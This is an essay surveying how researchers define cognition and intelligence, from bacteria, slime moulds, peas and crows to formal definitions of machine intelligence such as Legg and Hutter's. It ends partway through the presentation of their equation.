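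The memory is chemical. When food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface, the receptors become less active, and an enzyme attached to them adds fewer phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. CheY that carries phosphate causes a tumble by making the motors that turn the cell's tails, or flagella, change direction, so when there is less of it the cell keeps swimming. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors until they are as active as before. Because the tags are added slowly, they reflect the concentration of food a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the current concentration. Lyon reports that a cell has more than 10,000 receptors and that the memory lasts from seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the receptor protein.

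If the concentration stays high, the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate. This is habituation, a weakening response to a continuing or repeated stimulus, which psychologists count as a simple kind of learning. According to an account Lyon quotes, the discovery of habituation in bacteria gave some neurophysiologists "apoplexy" because they had believed it required a nervous system.

Nobody disputes this behaviour, and biologists understand its mechanism better than they understand almost anything a crow does. Steering by a four-second comparison is cognition in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, because nothing in it suggests reasoning or planning.

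Lyon's evidence for anticipation in *E. coli* is that the bacterium begins switching on the genes for digesting maltose when it meets lactose, which it encounters before maltose in a mammal's gut. When researchers raised the bacteria for 500 generations in conditions where maltose did not follow lactose, the bacteria lost this response but could still digest maltose. The response therefore depends on what earlier generations experienced, through natural selection. Romanes wanted evidence of learning within one animal's lifetime, and would have attributed the response to heredity.

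Discussions of bacterial cognition soon use the word "intelligence" as well. Lyon describes a formula for "bacterial IQ", which a microbiologist based on the size of a bacterium's genome and the share of it that codes for signalling proteins. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, has three signalling systems, while *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that hunts in packs, has 687. But the formula measures a cell's parts rather than what the cell can do with them, and it isn't based on the correlations between tests that gave human IQ its meaning. Lyon's review is about cognition, yet it describes *E. coli* in passing as not the smartest bacterium of its kind, "but no dummy, either".

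### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can spread over 900 square centimetres and creeps across the forest floor at up to five centimetres an hour, engulfing bacteria and yeasts. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and put food at the two ends. Over the following hours it withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, until a single tube ran along the shortest path between the two pieces of food. They concluded that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence". In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) credits that sentence with starting two decades of research.

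This slime mould started out everywhere in the maze and only had to leave the parts it didn't need, whereas a rat has to find its way through. The maze also had only four possible routes. Where one branch was about a fifth shorter than the other, the slime mould always kept the shorter one. Where the branches differed by only about 2%, it kept each about equally often.

The slime mould does this by pumping fluid through a network of tubes. Every part of its body contracts and relaxes rhythmically, which pushes the fluid back and forth, and food makes the nearby parts pulse faster. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow thicker, and those that carry little shrink. If two tubes of the same width join the same two points, the pressure across them is the same, so one that is a fifth shorter carries about a quarter more fluid. It therefore thickens, carries still more, and draws flow away from the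 other.

Later experiments gave the slime mould harder problems. Nakagaki's laboratory arranged food in the pattern of the stations around Tokyo, and in about 26 hours the slime mould connected them with a network comparable to the real railway in cost, efficiency and resistance to breaks. Reid and a colleague gave it a maze with more than 32,000 possible routes, and it only occasionally built a shortest path. When they changed the maze, it often withdrew completely and grew through again, and this time it always found a shortest path.

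The slime mould can also avoid places it has already searched, because it leaves a trail of slime and usually keeps away from it. The trail works as a memory outside the body. Reid and colleagues put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier, so that a slime mould heading straight for the sugar would get stuck. On clean agar jelly, its own trail helped it get out. When the researchers had coated all the agar with slime beforehand, the trail no longer stood out, and the slime mould navigated much less efficiently.

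A follow-up study found that this slime-trail memory helped in open mazes and simple enclosed ones, but not in complex enclosed ones, where a slime mould that had entered a dead end couldn't quickly go back over its own slime.

Reid defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information, and agrees that the computer he wrote on has it. By that definition the slime mould's trail is plainly memory, and the slime mould is cognitive in the broad sense. Nakagaki's word, "intelligence", is harder to justify. A person would use intelligence to pick out the shortest path, but the slime mould finds it by letting narrow tubes shrink. The Dartmouth group used the same kind of reasoning as Nakagaki when it called a machine intelligent for doing what would take intelligence in a human. Reid describes the same maze experiment as cognition, which commits him only to saying that the slime mould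 processes information.

### Peas in a Y-shaped pipe

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings can connect two events, which neither habituation nor the use of a slime trail requires. Pavlov's dogs made such a connection when they salivated at a sound that had come before food.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, put each pea seedling in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Peas grow towards blue light, but a pilot test suggested that the breeze from a small fan makes no difference to them. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm of the pipe, and an hour after it started, a blue light came on for an hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others it was always in the opposite arm. The researchers kept changing which arm had the light, so only the fan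 predicted where it would appear.

By the fourth day the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The 19 control plants got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last been. The other 26 got only the fan, placed so that following their training would take them into the opposite arm. Of theedlings trained with fan and light together, 62% grew towards the fan, while 69% of those trained with the two apart grew away from it.

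With 13 plants in each group, those percentages mean that 17 of the 26 grew where the fan predicted light. A fair coin tossed 26 times would land heads at least 17 times about 8% of the time. The result is impressive mainly because every control plant did the opposite. It would be much less impressive if the fan had merely interfered with the peas' response to the last light, so that they grew at random. In a second experiment, most of the seedlings trained during their normal daytime again grew where the fan predicted light, while those trained at other times did not.

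Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who did not know how each plant had been treated recorded which way it grew. Markel counted 203 plants in the main conditions, after excluding many that grew too fast or too slowly. The trained plants did not differ significantly from their controls in either group. If training had no effect, chance would produce differences as large as Markel's more than a third of the time.

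But Markel's control plants, unlike Gagliano's, showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that conditioning can't work unless the light reliably produces a response, just as Pavlov needed food that reliably made his dogs salivate. They suspected that light had leaked between Markel's closely packed pipes.

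Markel conceded in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that the weak response made learning harder to detect and that the close spacing let in more stray light. But each plant still got most of its light from its own lamp. Markel found Gagliano's controls the more surprising of the two sets, because thale cress, another much-studied plant, has barely begun to bend after an hour of light, and the peas' light came from a steep angle and had earlier come from the other side.

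Markel also used a different variety of pea, because the original was not available. Markel's extra tests can't settle whether the fan disrupts growth towards light, because there was so little of that growth to disrupt. The replication is good evidence that the effect isn't easy to reproduce, and weaker evidence that peas can't learn. Markel says such learning remains possible.

Little has changed since. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only Markel's attempt in its entry *Learning by Association in Plants*. *Debunking a myth*, a paper arguing against plant consciousness, reports that a review of mostly older studies of associative learning in plants found mixed results, and that nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, still treats Gagliano's result as a demonstration of such learning.

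Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, recommends describing what a plant does first, then finding the mechanism, and only then asking whether a cognitive word is justified. Research on the peas is still at the first step. Gagliano and colleagues suggested that chemical changes affecting which genes are active might store the association, but there is little point in looking for those changes until other researchers can reproduce the behaviour. If they can, associative learning will give the peas a stronger claim to cognition than habituation does, though anyone who calls associative learning non-cognitive in a rat should say the same of a pea.

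### Goals in other kinds of space

Levin, a developmental biologist and one of the four who wrote the 2021 paper, applies the word "intelligence" well beyond whole organisms. He borrows the nineteenth-century psychologist William James's idea that intelligence is reaching the same goal in different ways. James contrasted iron filings, which only press against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet or finds another way round it.

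Levin argues that the route to a goal can run through spaces other than ordinary space. Biologists can treat a growing embryo as moving through morphospace, an imagined space in which each point is a possible body shape. Lyon and Cheng report that Levin sees a "deep symmetry" between this and an animal finding its way around. Levin also writes of spaces of gene activity and of physiological states. He considers intelligence to be competence at reaching goals in any such space.

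In an experiment published in 2012, Levin and colleagues produced tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other parts were in the wrong places. In many of these tadpoles, the parts moved along unusual paths during the change into a frog, until the face was largely normal. A fixed set of movements would have left the faces as scrambled as before. Levin looks especially to electrical signals between cells, which he calls "cognitive glue", to explain how this happens.

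This is a behavioural definition of intelligence, close to Legg and Hutter's. Experimenters can test for it by moving the starting point or blocking the usual route and seeing whether the cells still get to the same result. But the experimenter has to decide what the goal is. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point, and nobody thinks it is trying to. The marble would fail James's test of getting round a wall, but some other things that aren't alive might pass it. *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* discusses self-propelled materials that follow gradients, avoid obstacles, signal and move in coordinated groups. Lyon's definition excludes them because they are not organisms. Levin has to either count them as a little intelligent or specify how much skill at getting round obstacles is enough.

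Levin also switches freely between the two words. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (Levin and Watson, 2025) has "cognition" in its title, but the first sentence of its abstract uses "collective intelligence" when discussing cells.

### If everything alive is cognitive

Chittka's complaint about broad definitions of "cognition" applies to this sort of movement. In the collection by Bayne and colleagues, he says that such definitions let people "make fashionable claims about organisms' intelligence". He wants to keep the word for processes that involve something like knowing or thinking, which require what he calls offline processing, meaning activity that goes beyond tracking what the senses are receiving. An animal that learns an object's shape through one sense and recognises it through another meets this standard.

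*E. coli* doesn't seem to respond to anything its surroundings don't supply at that moment, since its memory is only a slightly delayed record of what its receptors have met. The slime mould comes closer. In one experiment, researchers exposed it to cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and each time it slowed down. After three spells, it slowed down when the next was due, although the air had not changed, so it was responding to something not present in its surroundings. A rhythm inside the cell might be enough to explain this, though Reid says nobody has tested the idea. Chittka admits there is no clear line between simple learning and cognition, and suggests counting how many processing steps each requires.

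*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) sets out several other objections. Some critics say that what biologists call learning in a slime mould may only superficially resemble what psychologists study. Two studies described by Reid give this objection some support. In one, slime moulds got used to salt, apparently by absorbing it. In the other, repeated exposure made them avoid it more. The philosopher Carrie Figdor points out that the same equations can describe a bacterium and an animal without showing that their abilities are related. Others define cognition by a special kind of mental representation, and so find the idea of bacterial cognition absurd.

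Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims answer that people can be badly wrong when they confidently predict that distantly related species will have nothing in common. They give an example from developmental biology. The biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that it was "quite futile" to look for genes of common origin except in very close relatives, but in the 1980s geneticists found that flies and many other animals share a family of genes that lay out the body from head to tail.

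The story gives biologists good reason to look, but it doesn't show what they will find. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims warn that two organisms may have inherited similar abilities from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. Bacteria living in a film and neurons in a brain both signal by letting potassium through channels in their membranes, and in both cases the signals play a part in memory. Biologists still have to explain why the two kinds of memory are so different.

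A broader worry is that cognitive science would absorb most of biology. Cells use information to switch genes on and off, fight infections, heal wounds and digest food. If all of that is cognition, the word no longer identifies a distinct subject. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, fears that cognition would become indistinguishable from "the rest of life's functions". The paper prefers the term "coordination" for the way signals regulate semi-independent parts for the good of the whole. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims add that if all life is cognitive by definition, the origin of cognition is just the origin of life, and everything after it is elaboration. They would treat the question of which organisms are cognitive as an empirical one.

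Lyon's comparison with respiration suggests a reply to the worry that cognition would come to include all of biology, since respiration is also very widespread and nobody makes that complaint about it. But biologists can distinguish respiration from growth or reproduction by its chemistry. Lyon doubts that anyone can separate cognition from metabolism in the same way, even in people, because the immune system takes part in normal memory and learning. That may well be true, but it gives more reason to worry that cognition would include all of biology.

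The toolkit is a better defence because biologists can test whether an organism habituates, anticipates or combines several signals, and they need not decide whether all life is cognitive to do so. Some plants flower only after a period of cold, so they keep a record of the winter, but Rosciglione does not count this as learning. Rosciglione requires more than a stored record for cognition: a plant must integrate several signals according to context, select among alternative responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole organism. Rosciglione thinks plants can meet this standard without being conscious, and uses "intelligence" more narrowly than "cognition".

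The history of research on *E. coli* also suggests that biologists can do without the word "cognition". Lyon and Cheng recall that microbiologists made a series of fundamental discoveries in the 1970s about how the bacterium steers, but that hardly any cognitive scientists took an interest, even when Koshland proposed bacteria as a model for studying behaviour. The essay that introduced basal cognition in 2021 was among its journal's five most cited articles of the year.

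## The search for a definition of cognition, 2001 to 2025

Researchers who switched from measuring animal "intelligence" to studying animal "cognition" no longer needed a scale for ranking pigeons and monkeys, but their new word was not necessarily better defined. In 2001 the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa began a search for the mark of the cognitive, a condition or set of conditions that all and only cognitive processes would meet. In 2019 *Current Biology* asked eleven researchers what "cognition" means, and their answers differed much as the psychologists' answers about intelligence had in 1921.

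### Eleven answers

Four of the eleven, Heyes, Byrne, Suddendorf and Jennifer Mather, use the word in its broad sense. Mather, who studies octopuses, thinks only a very general definition can fit such different animals. Five want to keep the word for something more demanding. The remaining two, David Brainard and Ölveczky, offer no definition of their own.

The philosopher Tim Bayne doubts that any one definition could cover every legitimate use of "cognition", and points out that "gene" and "species" have no clear definitions either. But he thinks the search can reveal what is central to cognition, and he proposes that a process is cognitive to the extent that it uses concepts. A creature with concepts can recombine them, so one that can think "the lion wants to eat me" can also think "I want to eat the lion". It can also use a concept when what it refers to is absent, so a creature that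 represents lions only while looking at one does not have the concept of a lion.

Barbara Webb, who studies insects and robots, defines cognition as the ability to use a model. A cricket walking towards a mate's song doesn't qualify, and neither does an animal avoiding a smell it has learned to connect with a shock, because each is responding to something it can currently sense.

Webb borrows a distinction from AI research between model-free and model-based learning. Suppose a rat has learned a maze in which the left arm leads to food and the right arm to water, and it has always been hungry there. A model-free rat has stored only how rewarding each turn has been. If it is thirsty one day, it will still turn left until experience changes those values. A model-based rat has stored where each turn leads, so it can turn right the first time it is thirsty. Webb thinks that with model-based learning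 we can start to say that an animal knows what it is doing.

The stricter definitions partly overlap. Bayne asks for thoughts about absent things, Webb for goals the animal cannot currently perceive, and Chittka for processing that goes beyond what the senses are receiving. The neuroscientist Michael Shadlen lists "freedom from immediacy" among the basic features of cognition, and Kelly and Lea's "reflection" is a similar idea. But an animal can meet one of these definitions and not another. A bee flying back to a flower patch it can't see meets Webb's criterion, but Bayne would also want to know whether the bee can recombine its ideas about the patch with others.

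Byrne regards cognition as an approach to explaining behaviour, in which researchers ask what information an animal represents. They might ask whether it notices that some members of its group are familiar, then whether it tells them apart as individuals, and then whether it remembers how each treated it. Learning theorists instead rely on rates of learning and avoid representations. Byrne rejects sorting behaviour into cognitive and non-cognitive, and compares asking whether an animal solved a problem "cognitively" or "by learning" to asking whether apples fall because of Newtonian or quantum mechanics.

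The comparison is a little too convenient. Physicists found experiments in which Newtonian and quantum mechanics predict different results, and particular theories of learning and representation can also make different predictions about what an animal will do next. Byrne does say that the cognitive approach may turn out not to be the best one.

Heyes thinks "cognition" can stay vague because little in the science depends on its exact meaning. Like "life", it indicates a field of study, and researchers use narrower words such as "memory" and "attention" when they need to be precise. On this view, whether it is worth speaking of cognition in plants depends on how productive the resulting research is.

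Ölveczky is less relaxed about the vagueness. He spent a month asking colleagues who liked the word "cognition" to define it. They told him that cognition requires learning, that it isn't a reflex, that it depends on activity the brain generates internally, or that it relies on spatial maps. These answers don't fit together, since an animal might be born with a map rather than learn it. He objects that neuroscientists need to describe exactly the algorithms that neural circuits carry out, and that an inherited word like "cognition" doesn't help them do it.

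The change of word helped because someone who writes "cognition" and adds Shettleworth's definition has told readers what the subject is, which many people who wrote about "intelligence" never did. But anyone who uses the narrow sense still has to say which processes are demanding enough to count as cognition, which is about as hard as saying what makes an animal intelligent.

### Crows, stones and water

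A long dispute of this kind began with the rooks that Heyes compared to lever-pressing rats. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four captive rooks a clear tube partly filled with water, with a worm floating out of reach and a pile of stones nearby. All four dropped in stones until they could get the worm, using one to seven depending on the water level. Two of them, Cook and Fry, succeeded on their first attempt, as Yong (2009) reported in *Confirming Aesop*. The rooks later learned to prefer large stones to small ones, and to put stones in water instead of sawdust. In an earlier experiment, they had dropped stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food.

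Bird and Emery suggested in their paper that rooks solve such problems by causal and analogical reasoning. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Bird called crows and their relatives "remarkably intelligent".

Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, gave six tasks to wild-caught New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. They first trained the crows to drop stones onto a collapsing platform, then gave them 20 trials at each task.

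| Better choice | Crows tested | Objects dropped that followed the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Water-filled tube, not sand-filled | 6 | 76% |
| Sinking objects, not floating | 6 | 88% |
| Solid objects, not hollow | 5 | 89% |
| Narrow tube, not wide, with equal water levels | 5 | 39% |
| Wide tube with a high water level, not narrow with a low one | 4 | 87% |
| Tube with a hidden connection to the food, not one without | 4 | 49% |

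The 39% does not mean the crows preferred the wide tube. A crow needed about seven drops to reach the food in the wide tube and two in the narrow one, so even a crow choosing at random would put most of its objects in the wide tube. On the first drop of each trial, the crows chose the narrow tube 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

In the last task, called the U-tube, the food floated in a central tube too narrow for stones. A wider tube stood on each side, one marked red and the other blue, and a pipe hidden under the table joined one of them to the central tube. Children reliably solve this from about the age of eight, mostly by learning which colour leads to the reward.

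Jelbert and colleagues suggested that the crows' failure might be a sign of understanding. A crow learning only by association could have learned which colour led to a reward, whereas a crow that expected a stone to raise only the water it fell into might have been misled. Eurasian jays had also failed the U-tube task, and had failed to learn which of two coloured tubes to use when only colour distinguished them. But animals learn some connections much more easily than others, so a bird may learn about water quickly and about colours slowly without reasoning about either. Jelbert and colleagues also recognised that a crow might be unable to watch two tubes at once.

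Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, found that crows could tell apart tubes holding different volumes of water. They also reported that one of five crows solved the U-tube, the first success by any non-human animal. None of five solved it when the connection was left uncovered, so the crows' failures are hard to explain simply by their not being able to see the connection.

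Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, reexamined the published results and argued that initial preferences and trial and error could explain them. The crows' best result, with solid and hollow objects, may be an example. The crows strongly preferred solid objects from the first drop, before they could have learned how either kind behaved in water. They may have understood the difference, but the solid objects were also more like the stones from their training. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, a 2016 follow-up on crows and children, found such preferences in the crows but not in the children.

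Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, pooled the results of five papers and analysed every stone drop. When the birds chose between water and sand, the odds of choosing water rose by about 4% with each stone. The researchers' estimates imply that a typical bird chose water about a third of the time at first, half the time after some 16 stones, and about four times in five after 50. The early preference for sand may have been chance, but the improvement was clear, and it looks much like the gradual learning Thorndike saw in his cats.

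Hennefield and colleagues also compared what birds did after good and bad choices. After dropping a stone in water, a bird chose water again about 83% of the time, but after dropping one in sand, it chose water about 40% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. They concluded that the birds learned from successes but not from mistakes, which would be odd if they understood how stones raise water. The comparison may exaggerate this, because a bird that already prefers water will usually follow one water choice with another, however it learned the preference. Better evidence is that the birds did not learn later tasks significantly faster than earlier ones, as they should have if they had grasped a principle common to all of them.

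Nicky Clayton, who worked with Jelbert on the crow experiments, took a middle position in the 2019 collection. She thinks a combination of cognitive and associative processes best explains the results, and that inborn expectations about objects may also contribute. For example, crows and their relatives seem surprised when a stone fits inside a tube smaller than itself. A bird could plausibly bring some expectations to the task and learn the rest by trial and error, but the claim explains little until someone works out which part of the performance each process accounts for. Hennefield and colleagues conclude that these experiments cannot separate causal reasoning from trial and error.

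Byrne's question about what the birds represent may be easier to answer. The crows' errors in Jelbert's experiment suggest that they noticed differences between the objects they dropped more readily than differences in tube width.

### Flexible behaviour as definition and as evidence

Animal researchers often take flexible behaviour as the best evidence of complex cognition. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, argue that this reasoning is circular. Researchers commonly define animal cognition as the processes that generate flexible behaviour. Seeing a crow behave flexibly then cannot be evidence that cognition produced the behaviour, because that is true by definition.

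Scientists sometimes have good reason to build a cause into a definition. Biologists once had several theories of why animals fit their surroundings so well, some involving a creator. They defined an "adaptation" as a trait that natural selection had favoured for its effects only after natural selection had become the accepted explanation. Mikhalevich and colleagues point out that scientists have not reached similar agreement about what makes animals flexible.

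They therefore adopt Shettleworth's definition of cognition, which does not mention flexibility, and define flexibility separately. Behaviour is flexible if the rules that govern it can change with experience during an animal's life. A male fruit fly starts courting when he detects a receptive female's scent, but always goes through the same sequence, so his behaviour responds to his surroundings without being flexible.

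This breaks the circle but doesn't solve the harder problem of definition. The fruit fly's courtship is also cognitive by Shettleworth's definition, so researchers don't need flexibility to show that an animal has cognition. They want it as evidence of *complex* cognition, such as planning or understanding what others believe. Mikhalevich and colleagues say they don't know whether the abilities people call complex have anything in common, so "complex cognition" is about as hard to define as "intelligence" was. Mikhalevich and colleagues also recall that researchers stopped treating learning as a mark of intelligence after finding that honeybees learn very quickly. Chittka and colleagues objected that humans' failure to rank first was not a good reason to abandon that criterion.

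Even when intelligence and cognition are defined separately, flexible behaviour often fits several explanations. Chimpanzees are good at predicting what other chimpanzees will do. They may work out what the others want and believe, or they may only read outward cues, and decades of experiments have not settled which. Many researchers favour the second explanation because it seems simpler, and often cite Morgan's Canon in support, although Morgan denied that the canon was about simplicity.

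Mikhalevich and colleagues reply that a simple hypothesis can describe a complicated mechanism, and that evolution often produces complicated ones. Large brains have evolved several times even though they use a lot of energy, so the extra ability must sometimes be worth the energy, and natural selection doesn't always favour simpler minds. Existing knowledge that animals have the simpler ability doesn't settle the question either, because much of it may come from experiments that treated the simpler explanation as correct until someone disproved it. Mikhalevich and colleagues would instead look for more evidence, including evidence about how similar abilities evolved in distantly related animals.

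### The mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa wanted a stricter definition than most animal researchers need. They were arguing against the extended mind, the idea that a notebook someone relies on to remember things can be part of that person's mind. Their best-known condition is that cognition must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on how people agree to use something. A thought about rain is supposed to have this kind of content, but the words in a notebook stand for things only because people use them that way.

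In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin explains why proponents of a mark of the cognitive thought it was needed. Without one, scientists could recognise cognition only by its resemblance to standard examples. They would then credit it to too many things, because a non-cognitive process can often produce the same result as a cognitive one. Block's table machine is an extreme example of such a process.

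In 2015 Cameron Buckner proposed a looser definition. He collected the properties that animal psychologists already test for when distinguishing cognition from simpler processes, such as sensitivity to context and the ability to inhibit a response. Behaviour under cognitive control tends to show a cluster of these properties, but no single one is necessary. Buckner thought cognition was whatever kind of process made these properties occur together. This definition suits the crow experiments, where a bird may do well on some tests and badly on others, but it also leaves borderline cases.

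Facchin rejects Buckner's cluster as a mark for that reason, and because scientists can't use it to decide which approach to the mind is right or which disciplines belong in cognitive science. These standards are very demanding, and Facchin concedes that Buckner was only trying to distinguish cognition from association in a limited set of cases.

Facchin argues that nobody can currently supply a mark of the cognitive, whether for the everyday idea of cognition or for a scientific category. The everyday idea, Facchin says, varies too much from person to person. Part of the evidence is a Swiss survey in which 44% thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they were not. Facchin cites this result about intelligence as evidence of disagreement about "what counts as cognitive".

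Defining cognition as a scientific category leads to a circular problem. Some researchers think cognition is computation with symbols, some think it is the activity of a system that includes the body and its surroundings, and others think it is a form of prediction. These accounts contradict each other in places, so they can't all be right. Scientists would need to know what cognition is to choose among the accounts, but they can't find that out without relying on one of them.

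Experiments may not help, because the two sides can disagree about what counts as evidence. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that artificial neural networks could at best show how a brain might implement cognitive processes. If so, scientists could ignore even a very successful network when asking what cognition is. Facchin also finds disagreement within a single school, whose members agree that living things keep themselves going by predicting what they will sense, but disagree about whether all living things are cognitive.

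This is a good argument against expecting a strict mark soon, and Facchin allows that a future revolution in cognitive science could change the situation. It is a weaker argument against modest definitions, because a biologist can use Shettleworth's definition to explain what a study is about without expecting it to settle which theory of the mind is true.

Colin Allen argued in 2017 that cognitive scientists should be no more embarrassed about lacking a definition of cognition than biologists are about lacking one of life. He preferred to let different uses of the word coexist. Mikio Akagi also declined to choose one use over the others, but thought a description of cognition could be useful if it captured what experts disagree about. His 2021 account describes cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behaviour, and lets people interpret the parts of that phrase differently. Facchin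 describes this account as an orderly map of the disagreement, which does not specify what cognition is. That may be enough for readers who only want to know why scientists disagree about whether bacteria have cognition.

Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, blames part of the trouble on using the human version of an ability as the standard. Psychologists say that other animals lack "full-fledged" memory or language when their version differs from ours, but no biologist thinks the cat's skull is the standard and that other animals' skulls are not full-fledged.

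Figdor would instead compare abilities the way evolutionary biologists compare body parts. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk look different and do different jobs, but they are versions of the same inherited tooth. Similarly, birdsong and human speech might both use one basic ability to combine sounds into larger units, with humans able to build more elaborate structures because they have more memory to work with. Researchers would have to test this. Human language would not be the standard for comparison, even if it turned out to be unique.

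This clarifies what it means for two species to have the same ability. It doesn't determine which abilities count as cognitive, and Figdor acknowledges that most of the research has yet to be done. The method also depends on a family tree, so we can't use it to find out whether a computer program has the same kind of memory as a crow.

### A human model of mind in computational terms

Barton and Barrett think that animal researchers went back to judging other species by a human standard when they adopted the language of cognition. Early cognitive scientists, including Newell and Simon with their symbol systems, were trying to model human reasoning. Animal researchers welcomed this framework as an alternative to behaviourism and began looking for "working memory", "planning" and "executive control" in other species. Barton and Barrett argue that the computational terms made these human categories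 look scientific and neutral. Researchers ask whether crows are "feathered apes", but they don't judge apes by how closely they resemble crows.

Some critics complain that researchers routinely quote Shettleworth's definition of cognition, which includes perception and action, but then study only how the animal decides what to do. Researchers treat eyes, hands and beaks as nuisances to control for, much as Macphail did. If the critics are right, changing the word from "intelligence" to "cognition" did less to remove the old ranking of animals than it seemed to.

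Barton and Barrett also doubt that anyone can separate this middle part from the rest. Some brain areas that process vision are also involved in working memory and in handling numbers. The first visual area of a macaque's cortex is about half the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% as large as ours. So the human expansion is greatest in areas that are hard to label as either visual or cognitive. Brainard, who studies perception, describes a similar difficulty in the laboratory. Researchers can measure perception fairly independently of memory and decisions when they use simple stimuli, but their methods work less well with complex natural scenes.

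The body can also affect the result of a test that seems to be about thought. In one test, a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches someone hide it in another, and often still reaches towards the first. A baby who fails may pass if researchers put weights on its arms at the right moment, or stand it up. Barton and Barrett say that these changes should not matter if success depends on the baby's brain holding a stable concept of the toy. But a baby might know where the toy is and still reach the wrong way out of habit, in which case the weights would change only how it reaches.

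Their most general objection is that researchers have no agreed way to show that an animal has an internal representation. Scrub jays, for example, look for stored food as if they remember what they hid, where and when, but other explanations also fit this behavior, and critics can always ask for another control.

A defender of representations can accept much of this. Representations need not be human or independent of the body, and a bat's map of echoes is neither. The origin of a concept also does not settle whether it is useful. People invented maps and compasses, but Byrne thinks researchers learned a great deal about bird navigation by asking whether birds have something equivalent, because a map or compass in the head would have specific properties that researchers could test for.

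One such test uses pigeons that find their way by the sun. Researchers keep the birds for several days under lights set six hours out of step with daylight, then release them on a sunny day. The sun's direction changes by about 15° an hour on average, so a bird whose sense of time is off by six hours should set off about 90° from the correct course, and pigeons roughly do. The error is easy to explain if the bird has an internal estimate of the time and uses it to work out direction from the sun. Webb's test also works without a human standard, since researchers can change what an animal needs and see whether it immediately chooses a different route.

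Barton and Barrett accept that there are important questions about how animals are influenced by things they cannot currently sense, but deny that answering them requires representations. A defender of representations can answer that the pigeon's internal clock meets the usual definition of one, because it stands for the time outside, guides the bird's flight and can be wrong. A critic can call the same clock a bodily rhythm that helps steer the bird, and would predict the same 90° error.

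## Formal definitions of machine intelligence, 2005 to 2026

Barlow had objected to Macphail that nobody could measure differences in intelligence between species without an agreed definition that gave a scale. In the 2000s the AI researchers Legg and Hutter defined intelligence with an equation that gives such a scale and applies to anything that can receive signals and act on them. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a rival definition with a set of puzzles. AI systems have since solved nearly all the puzzles, but people still disagree about the definition.

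### What seventy definitions had in common

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments.

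Legg and Hutter had to leave much of what was in the definitions they collected out of their own. The psychologist Humphreys defines intelligence as the result of acquiring, storing, retrieving, combining and comparing information, which is nearly a definition of cognition. Herrnstein and Murray define it as "cognitive ability". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter explain why they did not follow these examples. Reasoning, planning and learning help an agent reach its goals, so they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that other agents might get the same effect from capacities that people lack. They also object that Terman's definition, the ability to think in abstract terms, only replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking.

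Most of the seventy definitions fit the common core, but it is partly Legg and Hutter's choice, because they made the definition behavioural by moving everything cognitive into the explanation.

### Rewards in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter needed their equation about goals to work for agents that can't understand instructions, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

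Legg and Hutter then had to decide how much speed should matter. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, earns an average of 0.2 per turn during that time, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let the timing of rewards in each environment determine how much speed matters, and considered only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An environment that gives most of its reward early favours fast learners.

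The definition is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
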